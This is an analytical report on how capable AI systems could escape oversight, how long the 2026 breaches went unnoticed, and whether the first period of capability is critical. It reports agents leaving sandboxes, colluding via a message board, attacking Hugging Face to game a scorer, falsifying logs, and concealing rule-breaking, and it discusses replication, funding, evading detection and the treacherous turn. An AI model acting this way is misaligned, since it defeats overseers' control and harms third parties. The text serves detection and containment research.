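Breaking out of a well-built sandbox may require finding a software flaw and developing an exploit, which is a way to use the flaw. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined both skills in Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April because of its hacking ability.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had seen little difference between the two models, partly because they compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both models scored near the maximum on several older benchmarks.

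The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 notable organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use to organisations that searched their own software, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantage was judging which ones were real and serious.

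Newer models have improved further. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without its safeguards. Descriptions of some of these flaws may have been in the models' training data, so results on unknown flaws are more informative. A Mozilla engineer said that each generation of Claude had left fewer and subtler bugs to find in Firefox, yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results. However, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports no sign that the model can develop novel offensive capabilities, although it at least equalled Mythos 5.1 on every hacking test in the document.

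An escape could require many steps, so tests of whole attacks are more relevant than tests of single flaws. AISI builds simulated networks in which an agent has to find and carry out a complete attack by itself. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found significant improvement on these simulations. Mythos Preview completed one of them, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Epoch AI. No other model had completed it.

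CyScenarioBench is another benchmark that requires models to complete tasks from beginning to end. Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of them, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Opus 4.8 16.6%, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro completed none. These scores are from June or earlier, so today's best models would probably do better. The scores are much lower than those for recognising known flaws, as one would expect when a model has to get many steps right in a row.

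### Running on someone else's machines

AISI also tests abilities that a system would need to copy itself to another machine without help. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that success rates on these tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The tests cover only some of the steps involved, so this doesn't mean a model had a 60% chance of escaping and spreading. But the latest of these results are about a year old, and models have improved a great deal since then.

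A copied model also needs suitable hardware. Companies don't publish the size of their frontier models, but one with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fill a terabyte of memory. Recent AI chips have around 200 gigabytes each, so the weights would need at least five chips, and a server with eight would leave room for the model's working memory.

If one such server generated 5,000 tokens a second across all its tasks, it would produce about 430 million a day. Chan and colleagues estimated that a model uses about half a million tokens to do a researcher's day of work, so the server could do more than 800 researcher-days of work each day. The work would be only as good as the model, but an escaped system could still do a great deal without a data centre of its own.

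Training a better model takes far more chips than running an existing one, so a system on a few rented servers could improve its scaffolding but probably couldn't train its own successor. Meanwhile, AI companies would keep producing stronger models, which defenders could use against it.

### Paying for the computing power

At an assumed $4 an hour for each chip, the eight-chip server would cost about $770 a day. A freelance programmer might charge that much for a day's work, so a system that could do a programmer's job and find clients could pay for its own server.

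Some evidence on whether models can earn money honestly comes from simulations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, includes Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. To do well, the model must keep a plan going over many decisions. An escaped system would also have to open accounts, pass identity checks and deal with customers who could report it.

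Theft might be easier for a system with strong hacking skills. Anthropic built a test from 405 smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency) that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Epoch AI lists a score of 100% for Mythos Preview. The test used only simulated money and previously exploited contracts, so the score doesn't show how much a model could steal from contracts in use now. But it suggests that lack of money would be a weaker barrier than the vending-machine simulation alone implies.

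### Escaping without leaving the company

A system might avoid having to obtain money and hardware by staying on its developer's chips. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) studied such "rogue deployments", in which agents run inside a company without its knowledge or permission, with the participation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Such a system would already be inside the company that holds the model's weights and some of the world's best hardware.

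An internal escape has fewer requirements than an external one, but it leaves the system where its developer has the most power. The company controls the building, the network and the electricity, and can stop every program on its chips without asking anyone. An internal escape would therefore be dangerous mainly if it went unnoticed, or if the system used the time to prepare a move outside or to influence the next model.

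### Working alone and staying hidden

METR's time horizons show that models can do substantial work without help on well-specified tasks. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on tasks whose results are easy to verify. Staying in operation for months would be different because nobody could give the system a precise specification, and people might be changing passwords and shutting down servers while it worked.

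The system would also have to hide what it was doing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also acknowledges that these capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes, and that relevant abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models grow. The possibility of sudden change matters more for how quickly control could be lost, because a reassuring result for one model might not apply to the next.

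Tests can also understate what a model can do. AISI found that models can sometimes deliberately underperform when told to. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no examples of this or of long-running deception, but a model that was good at concealment would be the least likely to be caught. Tests of hacking or replication have clear successes and failures, whereas a clean result on concealment could mean either that the model can't hide its behavior or that it hid it successfully.

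Staying in operation is probably the hardest requirement to test. A realistic trial would need a system running loose on real networks while people tried to remove it, which would create the danger the trial was meant to measure. Most evidence about this stage therefore comes from analysis and exercises.

### How fast copies could spread

Copying the terabyte of weights in the earlier example over a connection of one gigabit per second would take a little over two hours. If the company limited outgoing data to ten megabits per second, it would take about nine days. A simple network limit could therefore give staff a week to notice, provided the system couldn't get around it and somebody was watching.

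Once copies were running outside, their number would depend on how quickly they obtained servers and how quickly people shut those servers down. Suppose the number of servers would double every week if left alone. The total would then grow if people shut down less than half of them each week, and shrink if they shut down more than half. At 40%, the total would grow by 20% a week, and 100 servers would become about 620 after ten weeks. At 60%, it would shrink by 20% a week, and only about 11 servers would remain.

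A weekly doubling is only an assumption. A real system might spread faster at first if it had stolen money, then slow down as it ran short of money or suitable chips.

### Why containment might be quick

Few places can run a frontier model well. Most of the best AI chips are in large data centres, whose owners know which customers are using the chips and can cut off their access remotely. Payment firms can freeze accounts, internet providers can block traffic, and police can seize machines. These organisations already deal with fraud and cybercrime, so they wouldn't have to invent a response from scratch.

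A system would also become easier to notice as it made more copies of itself. A customer renting one eight-chip server could pass for a small business, but renting a thousand would cost about $770,000 a day, or $280 million a year. Cloud providers would probably want to know more about a customer that large. A system could avoid attention by staying small, but then it could do less.

Copies of one model tend to behave alike. Once investigators understood how one copy rented servers or earned money, they could look for the same pattern to find others. Defenders would have more computing power and, within months, better models than the one that escaped. A system that escaped early in the development of dangerous abilities might be a serious nuisance for a few weeks and then stop operating.

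### Why it might not be

People can't shut down a copy of an AI system until they find it. PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources* summarises a threat model from METR in which self-sustaining agents gather resources and run in hidden clusters. METR concluded that authorities would probably find it impractical to shut these clusters down, but it gave lower priority to a specific test threshold for this threat and concentrated on general autonomy and the ability to adapt. That is sensible, because a system that couldn't recover from setbacks wouldn't survive for long, however well it had copied itself.

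Weights are also just a file, so authorities could switch off every running copy and miss one in storage, which someone could start again months later. Removing nearly all copies of an ordinary computer virus is usually good enough, but a system that could plan and rebuild might recover from a single surviving copy.

Governments would also have to agree on what was happening. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US national security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They needed to know who or what was behind the attack before they could plan an international response. An attack by escaped AI could look like the work of a foreign state, and a government that suspected a rival might hesitate to share evidence that would help both.

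If ordinary methods failed to stop a rogue AI, the remaining ones could do great harm to everyone else. Vermeer's 2025 RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines three measures that the United States might in theory take alone, at short notice and with global reach: shutting down the internet worldwide, exploding nuclear weapons at high altitude to create an electromagnetic pulse that would damage electronics, and deploying specialised AI to fight the rogue system. All three have uncertain prospects, and the pulse, for example, could also damage electronics that hospitals depend on.

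Vermeer's paper shows how bad the choices become once a system has spread around the world. It doesn't show that containment would usually fail, because Vermeer deliberately left out more local measures. Protecting the weights beforehand is a much better option, and *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments strengthen this protection.

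Quick containment is most plausible when copies are few, need expensive rented chips, and are in countries that cooperate. It becomes less plausible with each week that the escape goes undetected. A system that started on one server and doubled weekly would have 16 servers after four weeks, at a cost of about $12,000 a day. A few phone calls to cloud providers might be enough to shut it down. After twelve uninterrupted weeks, it would have about 4,100 servers and be spending more than $3 million a day. Someone would probably have noticed the unusual customer before then, but they might not have realised it was an AI.

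## How long the breaches of 2026 went unnoticed

People can contain an escaped system quickly only if somebody notices the escape. In 2026, AI systems repeatedly acted outside their permitted bounds on real networks, and some of the organisations running them published detailed timelines. In the best-documented cases, which happened during training or testing, people took between fifteen minutes and nearly eight weeks to notice the breach, and they regained control each time.

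### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The longest delay was in the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack grew out of training runs for research models that OpenAI didn't intend to release. On 12 May, an agent that couldn't reach a file it needed left a note for other agents on an internal service that supplied them with software. The agents were supposed to work separately, but others found such notes and added their own. On 26 May, agents used the service to reach the internet without permission.

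An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who later handled the security response didn't learn what it meant. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. OpenAI says in its technical report that responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and saw that agents were using the software service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

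A week later, the agents were so active that the service crashed. The staff who repaired it found that agents had gained administrator control. They removed the agents' shared credentials, blocked the weaknesses they had found and rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July, and they soon had a new message board.

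Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the following days in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and shared them. Agents got into Hugging Face's servers the next day. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one part of the company's system to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They also copied private data and source code.

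The agents were trying to pass their test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of those may be impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from this unsolved set. Agents had quickly worked out how to produce the required answers by cheating, but they expected the automatic scorer to reject those answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for this kind of cheating, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

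Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an automated system that uses language models to sort security alerts flagged it. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the agents' last action at 14:14 on 13 July, after the security team cut off network access. That was just under two and a half days, mostly over a weekend, after agents first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

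When Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, it didn't know whose agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

Meanwhile, agents had turned back to OpenAI's own research network. A security tool raised an alert at 12:03 on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In the about five and a half hours between, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator control of a research cluster. One agent completed its assigned hacking task three minutes before the shutdown began. On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face recognised some of them as stolen. OpenAI disclosed its involvement the next day.

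### How to count the delay

The length of the delay depends on which event starts the clock:

| Event | Date | Days until the alert of 19 July |
|---|---|---|
| First note from one agent to others | 12 May | 68 |
| First unauthorised internet access | 26 May | 54 |
| Alert that staff traced to the hacking test | 27 June | 22 |
| Internet access regained after the rebuild | 8 July | 11 |
| First intrusion into Hugging Face's servers | 11 July | 8 |

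The 54-day figure best measures how long OpenAI failed to understand that its agents could leave their sandboxes. The 11-day figure is fairer to the security team because the rebuild had interrupted the agents' access. For Hugging Face, the 8-day figure matters most. OpenAI took one more day to connect its own alert to the attack.

OpenAI's staff saw important signs well before 19 July. One team saw the message board in May, responders saw it again in June, and by 5 July staff also knew that agents had taken over an internal service. But no one with the authority to stop the tests put these facts together. If the on-call staff had stopped the run on 27 June and investigated, they would have had two weeks to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. More sensitive alarms might not have helped much, because staff had already investigated one alarm and decided to let the test continue.

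OpenAI also didn't run its AI monitors on these tests, though it already used them to read the reasoning that many of its models write as they work. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, which would have cut the 11-day delay to about two days. The monitors may do less well on other incidents, because OpenAI improved them knowing what these agents had done.

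The volume of activity made the incident hard to reconstruct. Agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. A person spending ten seconds on each would need about 24 eight-hour days to look at them all. Wijk and colleagues gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Hugging Face also used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and finished in hours what would normally have taken days. It first tried commercial models, but they refused to process the attack data, so it switched to an openly available model running on its own machines.

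Agents had also falsified parts of their records. Wijk and colleagues found small false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The agents seemed to be trying to fool the automatic scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence that they were trying to fool people. Investigators would have a harder job if a system altered its records to mislead them.

Most of what is known about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. The outside investigators concentrated on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July, and their remit did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident. However, OpenAI's account is fairly credible because it reflects badly on the company.

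### AISI's three days

AISI had a similar problem less than a week after OpenAI's disclosure. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models, including 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases the agents failed only because people were careful.

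On the morning of 28 July, general security monitoring raised an alert about unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff looked at what the agent was doing, and within an hour they had stopped every run. By then the behaviour had gone on for about three days. AISI had no system for watching the exercise as it ran, so an agent that did the same things without sending unusual traffic might have gone unnoticed for longer.

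AISI had given these agents internet access, so they hadn't escaped from a sandbox. They crossed a boundary through what they did online, which is harder to monitor than whether they were online. An automatic alarm for any internet connection would have been useless in this exercise, because every run was supposed to have internet access.

### Fifteen minutes in September

By September, OpenAI had much better monitoring. On 20 September, a research model in training had to work out who had written a blog post. When ordinary searches failed, it found a way to reach the internet, tested the connection by asking an outside chatbot for the capital of France, and then asked the chatbot for help. *OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后* (罗, 2026) reports that monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes.

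The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. Staff were unsure whether to pause it, and someone eventually shut it down by hand. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports two and a half hours between the alert and the shutdown. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that the agent was running for two and a half hours. The two accounts differ by only about 15 minutes, and in both, stopping the agent took far longer than noticing it.

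| Case | Start | Detection | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | First internet access on 26 May, regained on 8 July | Alert at 12:03 on 19 July | Began at 17:37 on 19 July |
| AISI | 25 July | Alert on the morning of 28 July | Within an hour of the alert |
| OpenAI's research model | 20 September | Within 15 minutes | About two and a half hours later |

The fall from weeks to minutes is real progress, but the September figure of 15 minutes makes OpenAI's monitoring look slightly better than it was, because it covers only the attempt that OpenAI caught. 罗 reports that monitors had failed to flag earlier attempts to reach outside services by a similar route, and that a separate network monitor didn't cover this training environment.

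### Breaches found months later

Meta also disclosed a breach in August, saying that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), posted by Rep. Lieu's office. Meta said this happened because an outside testing company had mistakenly left the model able to reach the internet. Outside testing can delay a developer's learning of a breach, because the tester may have to notice it and then tell the developer. Anthropic said that Claude had hacked three companies, according to a headline in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that both companies' incidents happened during evaluations.

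OpenAI also reviewed its old records, and by mid-September it had found about 24 cases of agents misbehaving and notified dozens of outside organisations. In one case from June, an agent gained unauthorised access to a system connected to Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI told the Australian government in September, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the timing and manner of the notice unacceptable.

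The delay in the Australian case includes the time OpenAI took to find the breach and the time it took to report it. Requiring prompt notice can't shorten the first part, since a company can't report a breach it hasn't found. A government could require companies to search their records regularly, which would help with both parts.

### Why a fast halt doesn't mean fast detection

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set targets for its response times. Under its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff should get an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, they then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that in November the company added a way to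 stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

If everything works, a serious breach should end about an hour after the monitoring system detects it. On 19 July, agents read the 956 secrets more than two and a half hours after the alert, so a one-hour response would have stopped the tests in time.

But the clock for these targets starts when the monitoring system detects something, so the weeks before that don't count. In July, agents had been back online for about eleven and a half days when the alert came, and responders began stopping them five and a half hours later. Stopping them as soon as the alert came would have shortened the episode by only 2%.

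A fast halt would have made much more difference in September. By Forkast's count, the agent was online for about two hours and 45 minutes, but it would have been online for only about 16 minutes if staff had ordered a halt as soon as they got the alert. A faster halt is therefore most valuable when detection is already fast, and of little use while a company is unaware of the problem.

More sensitive monitors also tend to raise more false alarms. If a company ran 100,000 agent tasks a day and its monitor wrongly flagged one in a thousand, staff would have 100 false alarms to clear each day, which would take 50 hours at 30 minutes each. After a few weeks, they might dismiss a real breach. OpenAI also estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use, so a company under pressure to save money has a reason to monitor less.

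Automatic halts can avoid some of the delay, but each false alarm interrupts useful work. OpenAI is developing tools that can stop only agents of a certain type or those on a certain task. If these halts disrupt less work, staff may be more willing to use them on an ambiguous alert like the one on 27 June. Under the company's current rule for training, environments have no internet connection, and the system automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway.

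Stopping the agents that caused an alert may also leave other versions of the same model running. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the attack, and it had locked away their weights. It then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI's pauses gave its staff time to repair the sandboxes and extend monitoring. Right after the Hugging Face attack, the company stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also stopped internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

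On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time the company had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI said it introduced the new safeguards because of both the Hugging Face attack and its concerns about Astra's hacking ability. It kept its largest training run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August under new requirements.

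The September breach came about three weeks after the restart. OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the improvements made after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough. The first pause still helped, because without the new monitoring the September breach might have lasted for days.

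OpenAI then rebuilt its training environments to work offline and had its strongest models attack them. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, these models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. Finding weaknesses this way is better than learning about them from a security alert, because the company can fix them before an agent uses them during ordinary training. The method depends on the attacking models being at least as good at hacking as the ones in training.

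Anthropic didn't follow with its own pause. It argued that its safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That argument is hard to accept without more evidence, because Anthropic made it after disclosing its own models' break-ins.

Monitoring ordinary internal use can also help. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on one problem for a long time. Internal use revealed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed, so OpenAI suspended access. It later restored limited access (Tarre, *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, 2026). OpenAI published its account on 20 July, the same day its investigators connected other agents to the Hugging Face attack.

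### What kind of warning it was

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, thinks OpenAI's disclosure was mainly a public relations exercise and secondarily an admission of fault. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complains that few people seem willing to face the implications. Both views could be true, since a company can benefit from making its models sound powerful and still have evidence that they are dangerous.

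The evidence doesn't support the idea that the agents had turned against their developer in pursuit of their own aims, although some headlines called them "rogue". OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent, given it some tasks that were probably impossible, and removed safeguards that its customers' agents would have had. In preliminary tests, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products made attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. That reduction matters when estimating how often ordinary users' agents will break into other companies.

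The agents' motives are less reassuring. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task but went ahead because they thought it would help the group. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, then did so when another agent told it to. Others refused to take part. Companies will probably face such behaviour again, because they need to test models without some safeguards to learn what the models can do.

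People regained control in every well-documented case. OpenAI was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so it could stop them once it knew what they were doing. A system that had copied its weights to rented servers would have had eleven days to spread before anyone began looking for it.

It's hard to predict from the delays of 2026 how long an advanced AI system could go unnoticed. The July tests lacked monitoring that OpenAI now requires, so a similar breach should be noticed sooner. But the agents in those tests made little effort to hide from people. They posted tens of thousands of messages, crashed a service and set off several alerts. A system trying to stay hidden would avoid all of that, so it could take longer to detect.

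The known cases are also a biased sample, because breaches that nobody has noticed yet aren't counted in the average. OpenAI expected its review of past incidents to take months longer, and AISI is auditing its earlier evaluations for similar behaviour, so the breach that went unnoticed longest in 2026 may not have been found yet.

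## Whether the first period after a system becomes capable is the critical one

After each known breach of 2026, people could repair the sandboxes and carry on. Yudkowsky argues that they won't get a second chance if the system that fails is strong enough to defeat everyone. If so, most of the risk of permanent loss of control may come soon after a system becomes capable, and people should concentrate their precautions in that period. But some dangers grow with time, as people rely more on AI, AI builds its own successors and other developers catch up.

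### The first critical try

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that people have to succeed at aligning a superintelligence on the "first critical try". Scientists usually solve hard problems by getting them wrong many times, and he thinks they could learn to solve this one if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. But a misaligned system that was able to kill everyone would leave nobody to learn from the mistake.

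An attempt is critical only if the system could win. One of Yudkowsky's examples is a system that can get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the computers it hacks. Leaving oversight takes much less capability. A system might escape to a rented server and lose access a week later, so the first system capable of leaving oversight could appear well before the first critical attempt.

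For the first period to decide the outcome, four things have to be true:

- somebody builds a system that could take over if it tried;
- its developers can't tell beforehand whether it will try;
- people can't recover if it succeeds;
- it tries soon after it becomes able to.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a system will exist, because they expect people to limit the power of the systems they use. Whether one exists also depends on how strong its rivals are. If several companies had systems of nearly equal strength, one system might be able to escape but not to overpower the rest, unless the systems cooperated as OpenAI's agents did in July.

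Once a system has overcome all opposition, people almost by definition cannot regain control. But a system could misjudge its strength, and a takeover attempt that failed halfway would leave people alarmed and still in charge. Most of the disagreement is about what developers can learn beforehand and how soon a system would act.

### Behaving well until it is strong

Suppose a system has aims that its developers would reject. While it is weak, they can retrain it or switch it off, so it has good reason to behave as they wish. Good behaviour also earns it more access. Once nobody can stop it, it has no more reason to pretend. Bostrom calls the resulting change in behaviour the treacherous turn. Until then, developers can't use behavioural tests to distinguish the system from one that shares their aims, because both pass.

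A treacherous turn requires lasting aims, an understanding of the situation and the skill to hide those aims for as long as necessary. Some of that skill already exists. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes the model's abilities and risks. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing, early versions broke a rule they seemed to recognise and then tried to hide what they had done. One found the exact answer to an estimation problem by a forbidden method, and reasoned that its final answer shouldn't be too accurate. Another edited files without permission and kept the changes out of the files' history.

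Anthropic is fairly confident that the models were trying to finish their tasks and had no hidden long-term goal. It also found internal activity associated with concealment during these episodes, even where the models' written reasoning was ambiguous. Inspecting a model's internal activity might therefore expose a treacherous system that passes every behavioural test. But these models were not trying to defeat such an inspection, so the method may not work on a model that is.

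The treacherous turn makes early good behaviour less reassuring, but it doesn't show that the danger comes early. A system with a 30% chance of winning now and a 90% chance in a year would do better to wait, if it expected to still be running then. But it might be replaced sooner. Anthropic released a successor to Mythos 5 after twelve weeks, and another ten weeks later. A system facing replacement could act at once, with a 70% chance of failing and alerting people, or it could try to pass its aims to its successor. In the second case, the decisive moment might come several generations later.

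### Practice on weaker systems

Christiano's argument for gradual progress suggests that developers will have plenty of practice before the first critical try. Yudkowsky accepts that they can learn a lot from weaker systems, but doubts that the lessons will still apply to stronger ones. Developers can safely make mistakes only while training systems too weak to take over. They then have to rely on the resulting good behaviour in a system that is strong enough to do so, and that has options its predecessors never had. For example, observing a system that can't overpower its programmers doesn't reveal what it would do if it could.

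Yudkowsky uses deception to suggest how many alignment problems might appear late. Someone who knows nothing about the order in which these problems appear might guess that deception comes somewhere in the middle. Simple deception has now appeared in models far too weak to take over, so researchers can study it safely, but on this guess about half the problems are still to come. That estimate deserves little weight because it comes from ignorance of the order. Yudkowsky's more general point, that some problems may appear only in dangerous systems, doesn't depend on it.

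Researchers could try to produce problems in a laboratory before they arise in stronger systems. They would have to predict which problems were coming, reproduce them accurately and find solutions that still worked in those systems. Doing all of this would be difficult, but each partial success would remove one way for the first critical try to fail.

Failures have also led companies to change course before a catastrophe. In September, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from very low to low, citing uncertainty after the disclosures about models' behaviour in hacking tests. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. But if a system were good at hiding its failures, companies would have few to learn from.

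How much the lessons carry over depends on the size of the step from one system to the next. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* predicts that once AI has enough general intelligence to do science and engineering, it will vastly outperform people immediately or very soon after. So far the steps have been smaller. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. Even so, the results were consistent with a roughly on-trend advance.

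If steps stay that small, the first system able to take over will be barely able to, and its developers will have spent months with a predecessor nearly as strong. Faster research would make this less reassuring. At ten times today's pace, the ten weeks between two models would bring almost two years of progress at the current rate.

Developers may also not know when the critical period begins. METR couldn't set an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities because it had too few sufficiently hard tasks. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was able to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a high-level goal. Companies that wait for proof that a system is dangerous may start taking precautions only after the critical period has begun.

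### Models that suspect a test

Models are getting better at recognising tests, which makes good test results less reassuring. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, by Apollo Research's Hobbhahn, describes an early rise in this recognition from about 2% of cases to 20.6%. Developers don't have to teach this skill deliberately. OpenAI found that o3 and later models reasoned more about their situation over the course of training meant to improve their capabilities.

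Models can also suspect a test without writing it down. From Mythos Preview's internal activity, Anthropic estimated that the model privately considered the possibility in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. For Mythos 5.2, the company asked the narrower question of how often awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the figure as 43%, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, and criticises Anthropic for barely estimating how those choices changed. The change matters because a model that became more careful whenever it suspected a test would look safer than it was.

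A small experiment suggests that a model can behave better when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2, the version of Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, cheated in 34% of attempts. When peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it.

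peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, a test that Fable 5.2 recognises could understate its cheating about fivefold. This doesn't mean the model is waiting to take over, since it may simply have learned that cheating goes badly in obvious tests. But developers would have the same trouble interpreting its good behaviour.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that many properties that help people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

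### Six weeks inside the company

The first period usually passes before the public hears of the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that AI companies will first use their most advanced systems internally. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. METR had finished its observations on an early version of Mythos 5.2 by 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the model's release.

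A new model may have more freedom and more useful access in its first weeks of internal use than at any later time. This is also when the company's staff know least about it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that companies often use internal models with fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. An internal research system may also be able to change experimental code and start training runs, which a customer's chatbot can't do.

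Anthropic added a safeguard for this period when it developed Mythos Preview. Previously, staff could use a new version as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. This time, the company kept the first usable version out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen sets of checks. The team replayed a week of real requests from staff, ran tests while suppressing the model's awareness of being tested, and tried to get the model to steal its own weights. It refused, and the team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals.

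Anthropic acknowledges that the review missed the most worrying behaviour, which emerged only in later use. In one case, a simulated user told an early version to break out of a sandboxed computer and message a researcher. It did both, then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. The sandbox was separate from the machines that held the model's weights, so the model had not escaped Anthropic's control. The company saw a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions.

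A short review is likely to miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one session out of 10,000, a team that examines 1,000 sessions has about a 10% chance of seeing it. Once staff have run 100,000 sessions, the company should expect about ten cases. Anthropic also found it hard to imitate long working sessions in tests, and the small group with access during the review couldn't try the model in as many settings as the whole staff later did. Widening access in stages would let a company look for rare behaviour while fewer copies were running. Anthropic said it would repeat the review for future models.

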